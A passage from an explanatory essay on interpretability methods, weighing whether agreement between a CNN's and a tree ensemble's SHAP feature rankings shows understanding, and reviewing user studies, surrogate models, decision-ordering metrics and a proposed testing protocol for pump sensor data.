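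The last row is compatible with TreeSHAP's speed because the two results concern different outputs. TreeSHAP explains the ensemble's total score, which is a sum over the trees, so it can handle each tree separately. Bassan and colleagues explain the decision, which comes from comparing that total with a threshold and therefore depends on all the trees jointly. A researcher can quickly find out how much vibration added to a pump's score, but may not be able to find out whether vibration and temperature together guarantee the warning.

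These are worst-case results, and a particular ensemble may be easier. Even a large ensemble is readable if each tree splits only once, because all the trees that split on vibration, for example, add up to a single step-shaped curve. A thousand such trees reduce to one curve per feature. But such an ensemble cannot represent interactions between features, and researchers usually allow deeper trees.

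A readable tree can also share an ensemble's important features without matching its predictions. Wetzel (2025), in *Pairwise Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Models on Tabular Data*, trained a boosted ensemble on survey data, mostly from Europe, to predict how satisfied people over 50 were with their lives. Wetzel fitted a single tree with ten leaves to the ensemble's predictions. The small tree used features that also ranked among the ensemble's most important, such as self-rated health and whether the household could make ends meet, but it accounted for only 58% of the variance in the ensemble's predictions. Someone who memorised the small tree would have a useful rough guide to the ensemble, but would often be wrong about its prediction for a particular person.

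Agreement with a tree ensemble adds little to a person's understanding of a CNN. If an engineer can't predict the ensemble's outputs, learning that the CNN ranks the features the same way won't help the engineer understand either model.

### Whether familiar features are enough

A defender of premise 5 can drop the tree ensemble and argue from the features alone. An engineer who learns that a CNN depends mainly on vibration, temperature and time since service knows which sensors to check after a surprising warning and which sensor failures would matter most.

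Hase and Bansal's experiments give this reply some support. They tested 32 students on two neural networks, one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 from a table of personal details and one that judged whether film reviews were positive. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. The network was wrong on half of the cases, so students could not reliably predict its outputs just by working out the correct answers.

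LIME explanations raised the students' accuracy on the income table by 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20. Accuracy before any explanations averaged 71%. On the film reviews, LIME raised accuracy by only 1 point. The researchers tested five kinds of explanation and grouped the 2,166 responses by type of data and type of test, which gave 20 comparisons. Only one other gain was statistically significant, a rise of 9.5 points in counterfactual tests when students saw a similar example that the network had learned. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 comparisons, so either gain could be due to chance.

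The gain on the income table is still the best evidence here that named features help people predict a model. But LIME gave the students much more than a global ranking. For each example, it showed up to five features with signed weights, the sum of the weights, and a predicted output.

Even this much detail can identify the relevant words without showing what would happen if they changed. In one counterfactual test, the network had rated a review as positive, and students had to predict its output after several words were replaced. LIME had listed five words for the original review, including three that the edit replaced. Their weights were all below 0.04, compared with a baseline of 0.91, so nothing suggested that changing them would matter. The network switched to negative, and only 7 of 13 responses across all the explanation methods predicted this.

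The reply is weaker still when a CNN receives raw data. "Vibration" is a familiar feature because someone measured it, averaged it and put it in a column. If the CNN receives a recording with a thousand readings per second, each input is the reading at one moment, and a ranking that puts reading 412 first means nothing to an engineer. The researcher can merge the readings into one feature called "vibration", but this hides which pattern in the recording the CNN detected.

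The usual alternative is to show the scores as a heatmap over the image or signal. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether heatmaps help people predict the answers of CNNs that classify photographs. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed about 240 for each of three tasks. In each of three sessions, participants saw five images with the network's answers, and most groups also saw heatmaps. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without heatmaps. The table gives average accuracy over the three sessions.

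| Task | No heatmaps | Best heatmap method | Significant gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 82.5% (Grad-CAM) | Yes |
| Two families of leaves | 75.2% | 85.0% (SmoothGrad) | Yes |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 60.0% (plain gradients) | No |

The network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, and people could recognise this once heatmaps drew their attention to it. A control group that saw heatmaps unrelated to the network did slightly worse than people who saw none, so having something extra to look at does not explain why the real heatmaps helped.

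None of the six methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which parts of an image the network uses but not what it detects there. If a heatmap highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the viewer still doesn't know whether the network responds to their width, their shape or something else. In support of this, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Standard faithfulness scores did not predict which methods would help people.

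The experiment did not include SHAP, but SHAP heatmaps also show only where the important pixels are. Familiar features can therefore help when the ranking has recognisable names or the heatmap points to something obvious, like snow. They help much less with fine visual detail, which researchers often need a CNN to analyse.

### Trust and satisfaction

People may like an explanation that does not help them. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". A combination of four methods was among the highest rated, but it raised accuracy on the income data by only 0.3 points. Ratings did not predict whether a student would get the next answer right. On the same data, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points.

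Training in data science does not necessarily prevent this. Kaur and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 as they used SHAP and a tool for additive models. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. Wetzel's 2025 study of 129 people measured both how well participants felt they understood explanations and how well they answered questions about them. More educated participants felt they understood better but did not score higher.

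Recent studies of SHAP in medicine often report only opinions. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians gave a global SHAP ranking an average of 4.5 out of 5 for visual clarity and clinical usefulness. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that SHAP-based reports on heartbeats increased their trust. *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026) surveyed 14 health professionals about a model for pregnancy risks and reported a 71% preference for SHAP combined with readable rules, but only 55% trust. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians gave SHAP explanations average ratings from 3.6 to 4.6, but the paper states that these ratings are not evidence of clinical benefit.

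These ratings matter to anyone who wants clinicians to use a system, but none of them measures how often a clinician predicted the model's output or caught a mistake. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* found that, among 156 nurses, those who looked at SHAP explanations more often were also more satisfied, with a correlation of 0.456. The paper acknowledges that satisfied nurses may simply look more often, and that it did not test whether nurses read the rankings correctly.

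*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful study, in which 39 nurses and physicians evaluated explanations of a recurrent network that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Participants reviewed five patient cases with three types of explanation, including feature attributions from Integrated Gradients. On a scale from −2 to 2, they agreed on average that the attributions increased their trust (0.54) and their understanding of the model (0.74). Both averages were higher than those for the other two types.

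Besides collecting participants' opinions, the study asked them to rank the five features that mattered most for each patient and let them revise the ranking after each explanation. They changed an average of 0.81 positions after seeing an attribution, so the attributions influenced how they thought about the patients.

However, the researchers told participants from the start that the model had rated all five patients as high-risk, and an expert had confirmed that the cases looked high-risk. Participants therefore didn't have to predict the model's output and had no obvious false alarms to catch. The influence on their rankings would be welcome only if the model was right, and Brown and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations led to worse decisions when the model's prediction was wrong.

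Other studies have found mixed effects on behaviour. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations that highlighted features of the individual image than with explanations based on typical examples. It also cites a 2021 finding that clinicians may say they doubt an AI system's advice and follow it anyway. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* notes that explanations can raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged. Higher trust is only desirable if the model is reliable, and a questionnaire about trust doesn't measure reliability.

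### Comparing rankings with experts

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists approved of SHAP partly because its top features matched their expectations. One said of a highly ranked blood marker, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Another admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Some researchers turn this kind of approval into a score. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) describes a study that checked only whether each explanation contained all the evidence that clinicians considered significant. Chen and Fan's comparison with a landslide field report was a similar check.

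Bobes-Bascarán, Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanatory Capabilities of Machine Learning Models in Medical Diagnostics*, made the comparison with medical guidelines as well as experts. They trained tree models on 181 patients with pancreatic cancer to predict who received chemotherapy. A panel of oncologists graded the features by relevance, and the researchers derived a second set of grades from treatment guidelines. They then turned the models' feature importance into the same grades, with a weight of 3 for highly relevant, 2 for relevant, 1 for barely relevant and 0 for unranked features. If the n features have weights a₁ to aₙ in one list and b₁ to bₙ in the other, the weighted Jaccard similarity is:

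$$J_W=\frac{\min(a_1,b_1)+\dots+\min(a_n,b_n)}{\max(a_1,b_1)+\dots+\max(a_n,b_n)}$$

It is 1 if the grades are identical and 0 if the lists share no ranked features. The table shows the results for SHAP.

| Number of features | XGBoost and guidelines | XGBoost and experts | Single tree and guidelines | Single tree and experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 14 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
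| 5 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The often-quoted score of 0.40 applies only to the largest set of features. With five features, the same type of model and explanation method score about 0.7. A researcher could make XGBoost's reasoning look much closer to the experts' just by removing features.

A simple baseline ignores the models and grades every feature as "relevant". With all 27 features, it scores 0.57 against the guidelines and 0.59 against the experts. With five features, it scores 0.82 and 0.75. It scores higher than XGBoost's SHAP grades in all four comparisons.

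XGBoost scores well on this measure because it spreads importance over many features, as the experts and guidelines do. Bobes-Bascarán and colleagues notice this and call XGBoost's behaviour more "human". The single tree scores much lower, even though it is the only one of the two that a doctor could work through by hand. It was also at least as accurate, with 62% of predictions correct on 27 features compared with 59% for XGBoost.

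The models' low accuracy is another reason to be cautious about the agreement between their rankings. Of the 181 patients, 117 had chemotherapy, so predicting it for everyone would be right about 65% of the time. The best models reached 66%. The proportion may have been different among the test patients, but these models had probably learned very little about who receives chemotherapy. Their rankings could still look sensible to an oncologist, partly because oncologists had chosen the features.

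Comparing a ranking with expert opinion can still reveal problems. With 27 features, SHAP gave the year of diagnosis the highest grade in both models, while the guidelines implied that it was barely relevant. Treatment may have changed over the years, or the models may have found a shortcut, and a doctor would want to know which. But a good match shows only that the ranking is plausible, because the experts graded what should matter for treatment and nobody asked them to predict what the model would recommend for a patient.

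In the study by Brown and colleagues, clinicians changed their own rankings after seeing the model's attributions. So if experts give their grades after seeing a SHAP plot, some of the agreement may come from the plot.

### A bond-default score for interpretability

Zhang, Chen and Tian (2025), in *A Method for Evaluating the Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, take a more direct approach and calculate a model's interpretability from the agreement between two explanation methods. They trained four models on 16 financial measures of 6,471 bond issuers, 50 of which defaulted the following year. For each model, they averaged every feature's LIME scores over the test companies and did the same for its SHAP scores. This gave two lists of 16 numbers, z and w, and the model's interpretability is their cosine similarity:

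$$\text{interpretability}=\frac{z\cdot w}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Logistic regression scored 0.35, a single decision tree 0.17, a random forest 0.14 and XGBoost −0.02. Zhang and colleagues argue that this order is evidence that the measure works, since it matches the common view that simpler models are more interpretable.

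Their argument resembles the one from matching feature rankings. They compare two methods on one model instead of one method on two models, but they also treat agreement between lists of numbers as a sign that people can understand something. Neither argument involves testing people, so both are functionally grounded. Two methods could agree perfectly about a model whose decisions nobody can predict, and they could disagree about a simple model because they answer different questions.

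The calculation also has a serious problem because it averages signed scores, so positive and negative effects cancel. For interventional SHAP, if the same companies serve as both the cases and the background data, every feature's average is exactly zero, however important the feature is. This happens because swapping a case with a background company reverses the sign of every score. With separate background data, the averages mainly reflect how the test companies differ from the background companies.

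This may explain the strange scores for logistic regression. Income growth has an average SHAP value of 23.48, while the next largest in magnitude is −3.73. A value of 23 is impossible on a probability scale, so these scores are probably in log-odds, where a few companies with extreme growth could dominate the average. Without income growth, the cosine similarity for logistic regression falls from 0.35 to −0.49, which would make it the least interpretable of the four models unless the others fell further.

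Zhang and colleagues also count how often LIME and SHAP agree on the direction of a feature's effect. They report agreement on nine features for logistic regression and only three for XGBoost. But the signs in their tables match on eight features for logistic regression and 11 for XGBoost, which would make XGBoost the more interpretable model by this measure.

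## Tests that give stronger evidence than matching rankings

A researcher who has both the CNN and the tree ensemble can compare their outputs as well as their feature rankings, and can check whether a simpler model or a person can reproduce those outputs. These tests take more work than comparing rankings, but they give more direct evidence of whether people can understand the CNN's decisions. They complement the deletion and randomisation tests described earlier, which check one ranking against one model.

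### Rebuilding a CNN's decisions from readable variables

Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2020), in *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, tried to replace a CNN with a few variables that physicists can interpret. The CNN classified jets, narrow sprays of particles from a collision, as coming from either a W boson or an ordinary quark or gluon. Its input was a 32 × 32 image of each jet's simulated energy deposits.

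Physicists already had six variables for this task, including the jet's mass. A small network using only these six had an AUC of 0.9504, compared with 0.9531 for the CNN. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a random W jet a higher score than a random ordinary jet.

Two models with the same AUC can still make different decisions. The researchers therefore introduced average decision ordering (ADO), which is the share of pairs that two models put in the same order:

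$$\text{ADO}(f,g)=\frac{1}{n_s n_b}\sum_{s}\sum_{b}\mathbf{1}\bigl[(f(s)-f(b))\,(g(s)-g(b))\ge 0\bigr]$$

Here f and g are the two models, s runs over the nₛ cases of one class (the W jets), and b runs over the n_b cases of the other. The bracket equals 1 if both models order the pair the same way and 0 if they don't. An ADO of 1 means they order every pair the same way, and 0.5 means their orderings are unrelated.

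Suppose two models score four pumps:

| Pump | Failed? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | No | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 4 | No | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Pairing each failed pump with each healthy one gives four pairs. Each model orders three of them correctly, so both have an AUC of 0.75. But model A misorders pumps 2 and 3, while model B misorders pumps 1 and 4. They therefore agree on two of the four pairs, which gives an ADO of 0.5.

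Faucett and colleagues used ADO to search for readable variables that would bring the small network closer to the CNN:

1. Find the pairs that the CNN and the small network order differently.
2. For each candidate variable, calculate how often it orders these pairs as the CNN does.
3. Add the best candidate to the small network's inputs and retrain it.
4. Repeat until the small network matches the CNN closely enough.

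The candidates were 7,545 energy flow polynomials. Each is a sum over the cells of the image that combines the cells' shares of the jet's momentum with the distances between cells.

| Inputs to the classifier | AUC | ADO with the CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Six known variables | 0.9504 | 0.971 |
| Six known variables and one from the search | 0.9528 | 0.971 |
| Mass, momentum and seven from the search | 0.9528 | 0.974 |
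| Mass, momentum and 486 candidates | 0.9535 | 0.978 |
| The image (the CNN itself) | 0.9531 | 1 |

One new variable almost eliminated the difference in AUC. The search also worked from a much simpler starting point of only the jet's mass and momentum. When the correct labels guided this second search instead of the CNN, the AUC never rose above 0.951. Some W jets look so much like ordinary jets that no classifier could rank the two correctly, but a search guided by labels keeps selecting variables to correct the order of such pairs.

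An ADO of 0.971 is high even for two accurate models. If the CNN and the six-variable network made unrelated errors, they would agree on about 0.908 of the pairs, because both would be right on 0.9531 × 0.9504 of them and both wrong on 0.0469 × 0.0496. Adding the new variable made the small network about as accurate as the CNN, but the ADO stayed at 0.971, so their decisions did not become noticeably more alike. Comparing two separately trained copies of the CNN would show how much of the remaining 3% disagreement is random variation.

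The third-ranked candidate, a simple count of the cells that contain energy, also worked, raising the AUC to 0.9525. The chosen variable is much harder to understand, since it multiplies four momentum shares and four distances for every group of four cells, then sums the products. Physicists can still say that it detects energetic particles travelling in at least three directions. But the network that combines the seven variables has three hidden layers of 300 units each, and the researchers did not test whether a physicist could predict its output.

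### Later searches in particle physics

*Learning to Identify Electrons* (Collado, Howard and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to another CNN, and it worked again. Seven standard variables gave an AUC of 0.945, compared with 0.972 for the CNN. Adding one variable from the search to the seven raised their AUC to 0.970. A different variable, the sum of the squared momentum shares, did equally well, so the variable found by the search was again sufficient but not necessary.

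Both studies used simulated collisions. *Learning to Isolate Muons in Data* (Witkowski, Nachman and Whiteson, 2023) used real ones, with a network that takes a list of particles instead of an image. Adding one variable to the readable substitute raised its AUC from 0.848 to 0.871, compared with 0.874 for the network. An earlier study using simulated data had not selected this variable, and the variables it did select performed slightly worse on the real data. A readable substitute for a network may therefore depend on the data used to find it.

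*Learning to Identify Semi-Visible Jets* (Faucett, Hsu and Whiteson, 2022) is closer to a comparison between a CNN and a tree ensemble. It compared a boosted tree model using 15 standard variables with a network using lists of particles, in six simulated scenarios. In two scenarios the AUCs were practically equal, but the models ordered about 16% and 20% of the pairs differently (ADOs of 0.844 and 0.805). A comparison of accuracy alone would have missed this disagreement. Unrelated errors would have produced ADOs of about 0.69 and 0.63, so the models shared many of their mistakes.

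The search was much less successful in the other four scenarios. The network had the higher AUC in all four, and one added variable closed the gap in only one. In the hardest case, on a more heavily filtered version of the data, 200 added variables reduced the gap only from 0.021 to 0.010. These jets contained about 60 particles on average, so the added variables outnumbered the particles they were meant to summarize. This negative result is useful because it shows that the network's advantage there had no compact description among the candidate variables.

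*Feature Selection with Distance Correlation* (Das, Kasieczka and Shih, 2022) proposed a different search, which scores a set of variables by its overall statistical dependence on the reference output. On a related task, it needed nine variables to perform about as well as the ADO search with 17. The paper also included two checks that other searches could copy. Randomly chosen variables helped too, but less than the selected ones, and repeating the search produced the same six leading variables.

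Neither search found a classifier that matched LorentzNet, one of the strongest networks on that task. When both were set to keep 30% of the wanted jets, the nine-variable classifier let through one in 1,249 unwanted jets and LorentzNet one in 2,195. This difference looks small in their AUCs, which are 0.982 and 0.987.

### Fitting a small model to the CNN's outputs

A surrogate model is a simple model trained to reproduce another model's outputs instead of the true labels. The recipe in *ReasonX* (2026), which takes a few lines of code, is to train a neural network, replace the training labels with the network's predictions, and fit a decision tree up to three tests deep. Such a tree has at most eight leaves, so a person can follow all of it. In *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023), Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues studied trees with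 a small additive model at each leaf, which can describe gradual effects with fewer splits.

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the original model's. It is usually measured on a finite set of cases, and the two models might differ on others. For tree ensembles, an exact match is possible. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer that turns an ensemble into the smallest single tree with identical outputs, though even that tree may be too large to read.

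High overall fidelity can be misleading when the CNN and the tree ensemble already agree on most cases. Suppose they give the same warning for 92% of pumps. A surrogate that copied the ensemble would match the CNN 92% of the time without capturing anything specific to the CNN. Suppose another surrogate matches the CNN on 98% of the pumps where the two models agree and 48% of those where they disagree. Its overall fidelity is 94%, but when the models disagree, it predicts the CNN's output no better than a coin toss. The researcher should therefore report fidelity separately for the disagreements, using pumps that were not used to fit the surrogate.

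*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) gives a real example of a surrogate that closely matches a network's outputs but loses its accuracy advantage over a linear model. A network that predicted medical insurance costs explained 87% of their variance, compared with 78% for an ordinary linear model. A linear surrogate explained 92% of the variance in the network's outputs but only 67% of the variance in the actual costs. The size of this drop is odd because, if all the fits and scores used the same data, a linear correction would raise the network's figure from 87% to about 98%. The network may therefore have had a systematic error.

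In another of Eshbaugh's tests, fidelity depended heavily on which cases were tested. A network was trained on housing data from the middle 80% of the income range, and its linear surrogate had a fidelity of about 0.65 within that range but only 0.289 in the lowest 10%. These were small networks, and the problem may well be worse for larger ones. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) found that linear and ordinary tree surrogates became less accurate even around single cases as the network grew more complex.

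A surrogate can also match a model's predictions while using different variables. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 methods for turning a random forest into something readable in *Interpreting Random Forests*. In simulations with linear effects, a linear surrogate reproduced the forest's predictions well but matched its use of variables poorly. In two other simulations, the method that picks the forest's most typical tree came closest to the forest's use of variables but furthest from its predictions. The second result is a reason not to infer similar decisions from similar features.

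A surrogate model can be trained to predict when two models disagree. In *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023) label each case by whether two models give different answers, fit a decision tree to these labels, and turn the branches that predict disagreement into rules. For a CNN and a tree ensemble, a rule might be "they disagree when vibration and temperature are both low", which an engineer could check.

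The researchers tested this on pairs of random forests, with some records altered in the second forest's training data. On electricity data with a large, abrupt change, seven or eight rules on average found 82% of the disagreements, and 86% of the cases they flagged were real disagreements. With small random changes and the same minimum rule size, the method produced two rules on average and found only 25% of the disagreements. If a CNN and a tree ensemble disagree in many small, scattered regions, a short list of rules will miss most of the disagreements.

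### Changing one feature at a time

Another test is to change one feature of a pump and record how each model's output responds. If the rankings describe the models well, changing vibration should usually move both outputs more than changing outlet pressure. The researcher can also check whether the outputs move in the same direction, which cannot be read from the global rankings.

This test would distinguish the two earlier models with identical global SHAP scores, one of which averages vibration and temperature while the other multiplies them. Changing vibration from low (−1) to high (1) raises the averaging model's output by 1 for every pump. The same change raises the multiplying model's output by 2 for hot pumps and lowers it by 2 for cool ones.

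The researcher can take the replacement vibration data from another pump with similar temperature, flow, pressure and time since service, to avoid combinations of values that no real pump could have. If the CNN takes raw recordings, the researcher can swap the whole vibration channel and then recalculate the tree ensemble's columns from the edited recording, so that both models receive the same change.

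This test works only for pumps that have a suitable match. It can also miss effects that appear only when two features change together. For example, if a model gives a warning only when vibration and temperature are both high, raising either one alone will not trigger a warning for a cool, steady pump.

Faucett, Hsu and Whiteson did a related experiment on jets, which are groups of particles. They removed the parts of each jet that carried little momentum, then retrained both the network and the boosted trees. In one scenario, the network's advantage in AUC shrank from 0.024 with nothing removed to −0.001 with the strictest filter. In another, it fell only from 0.049 to 0.021. This is good evidence that much of the network's extra information came from low-momentum particles. But because they retrained the models, the experiment shows where the useful information was, not how a single trained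 network responds to a change in its input.

### Planting a shortcut

A researcher can test whether comparing rankings would expose a shortcut by deliberately adding one to the data. For the pumps, the researcher could add a faint tone to the vibration recordings of most pumps that later failed, train both kinds of model once with the tone and once without it, and compare the rankings.

The first step is to test whether the models learned the shortcut by moving the tone to the healthy pumps in the test recordings. If they did learn it, their accuracy should collapse. If only the CNN learned it, perhaps because the tree ensemble's columns average the tone away, the rankings might differ, which would be a useful warning. If both learned it, the rankings will probably still agree, because vibration was already the top feature and a tone in the vibration channel would keep it there.

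A blind test can measure this. Someone looks at 20 pairs of rankings, each from a CNN and a tree ensemble, and guesses whether the models' training data contained the tone, as it did for half of the pairs. Random guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

Studies of single networks give mixed evidence on whether explanations can reveal an unknown shortcut. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tests whether they reveal a shortcut to someone unaware of it, and cites an earlier finding that feature attributions were ineffective when the artefact was not visible. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may succeed. Both experiments compare explanations from models trained with and without the shortcut, but a researcher with an unknown shortcut has no clean model for comparison,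 and a tree ensemble trained on the same contaminated data cannot serve as one.

A planted tone is also easier to find than most real shortcuts, so rankings that reveal it might still miss a subtle difference between two clinics or two brands of sensor. If the rankings miss the tone, there is little reason to rely on them for anything harder to find.

### A protocol for pump recordings

Suppose the water company has one-minute recordings from many pumps. Each recording has four sensor channels (vibration, bearing temperature, flow rate and outlet pressure) and a fifth that repeats the hours since service. The CNN takes the recordings as input, while the boosted-tree model takes a table of averages, peaks and spreads, with each column calculated from a single channel.

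1. **Split the data by pump.** No pump should appear in both training and test data. Choose the measures of agreement before training anything.
2. **Train ten copies of each model.** Use a new random sample of the training pumps each time, since changing only the random seed may leave a boosted-tree model unchanged.
3. **Explain every copy in the same way.** Treat each channel as one feature, use log-odds for both models, and replace unknown channels with those from the same 100 background recordings. Recalculate the table for the tree model after each replacement. Five channels form only 32 groups, so 3,200 runs per recording give the exact interventional SHAP values for both models.
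4. **Compare the rankings.** This gives 100 pairs of a CNN and a tree model, 45 pairs of CNNs and 45 pairs of tree models. Compare their agreement with the chance and model-free baselines described earlier.
5. **Repeat steps 2 to 4 with shuffled labels.** Shuffle the failure labels among the training pumps, so that the models have nothing real to learn. Some agreement may remain. For example, Mairhöfer and colleagues note that a common tree-building method favours variables with many possible split points.
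6. **Compare the decisions.** Calculate the ADO, fit a small tree to the CNN's outputs, and change one channel at a time.
7. **Repeat steps 2 to 4 with a planted tone.**
8. **Ask people to predict the CNN's outputs.** Use one CNN, chosen in advance, and pumps that nobody has used in the earlier steps.

For the last step, the company could randomly assign 90 maintenance engineers to three equal groups. All three would study the same example recordings with the CNN's warnings. The second group would also get the CNN's feature ranking, and the third would get both models' rankings and learn how closely they match. The difference between the second and third groups would measure what the comparison with the tree model adds.

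Each engineer then predicts whether the CNN will give a warning for 40 new recordings, without seeing any explanations. The CNN should be wrong on half of them, as in Hase and Bansal's experiments. The tree model should agree with the CNN on half of the recordings the CNN gets right and half of those it gets wrong, so an engineer who could predict the tree model perfectly would match the CNN only 50% of the time. In a separate round with other recordings, the engineers see the CNN's answers and mark the ones they think are wrong.

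If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the difference between two groups will have a margin of error of about 5 points. A smaller study could easily miss a useful improvement.

| Test | Outcome | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | CNNs agree with tree models as often as with each other | The type of model makes little difference to the ranking of channels |
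| Retraining | CNNs disagree among themselves | A match between one CNN and one tree model is weak evidence |
| Shuffled labels | Agreement stays as high as before | The data format or the explainer can produce the match without any real pattern |
| Shuffled labels | Agreement falls to chance | The match depends on the labels, though both models may still use a shortcut |
| ADO | Low, although the rankings match | The models use the same channels but decide differently |
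| ADO | As high as between two CNNs | The tree model is a good stand-in for the CNN on pumps like these |
| Small tree | High fidelity, including on disagreements | The CNN's decisions have a short, readable approximation |
| Small tree | High fidelity only where the models agree | The approximation misses what is specific to the CNN |
| One-channel changes | Outputs move by similar amounts in the same direction | The models respond alike to the changes tested |
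| One-channel changes | Outputs move in opposite directions | The matching rankings hide a difference that matters to an engineer |
| Planted tone | Both models learn it and the rankings still match | Agreement does not protect against this kind of shortcut |
| Planted tone | The rankings diverge | The comparison can detect this shortcut, but perhaps not others |
| People | The second group does better than the first, and the third does no better than the second | The CNN's ranking helps people predict it, but the match with the tree model adds nothing measurable |
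| People | The third group does better than the second | Information about the tree model helps these engineers predict the CNN |
| People | All three groups score about the same | Neither the ranking nor the match gives engineers a measurable advantage |
| People | Engineers predict the CNN well but miss its errors | They can anticipate its decisions without being able to judge them |
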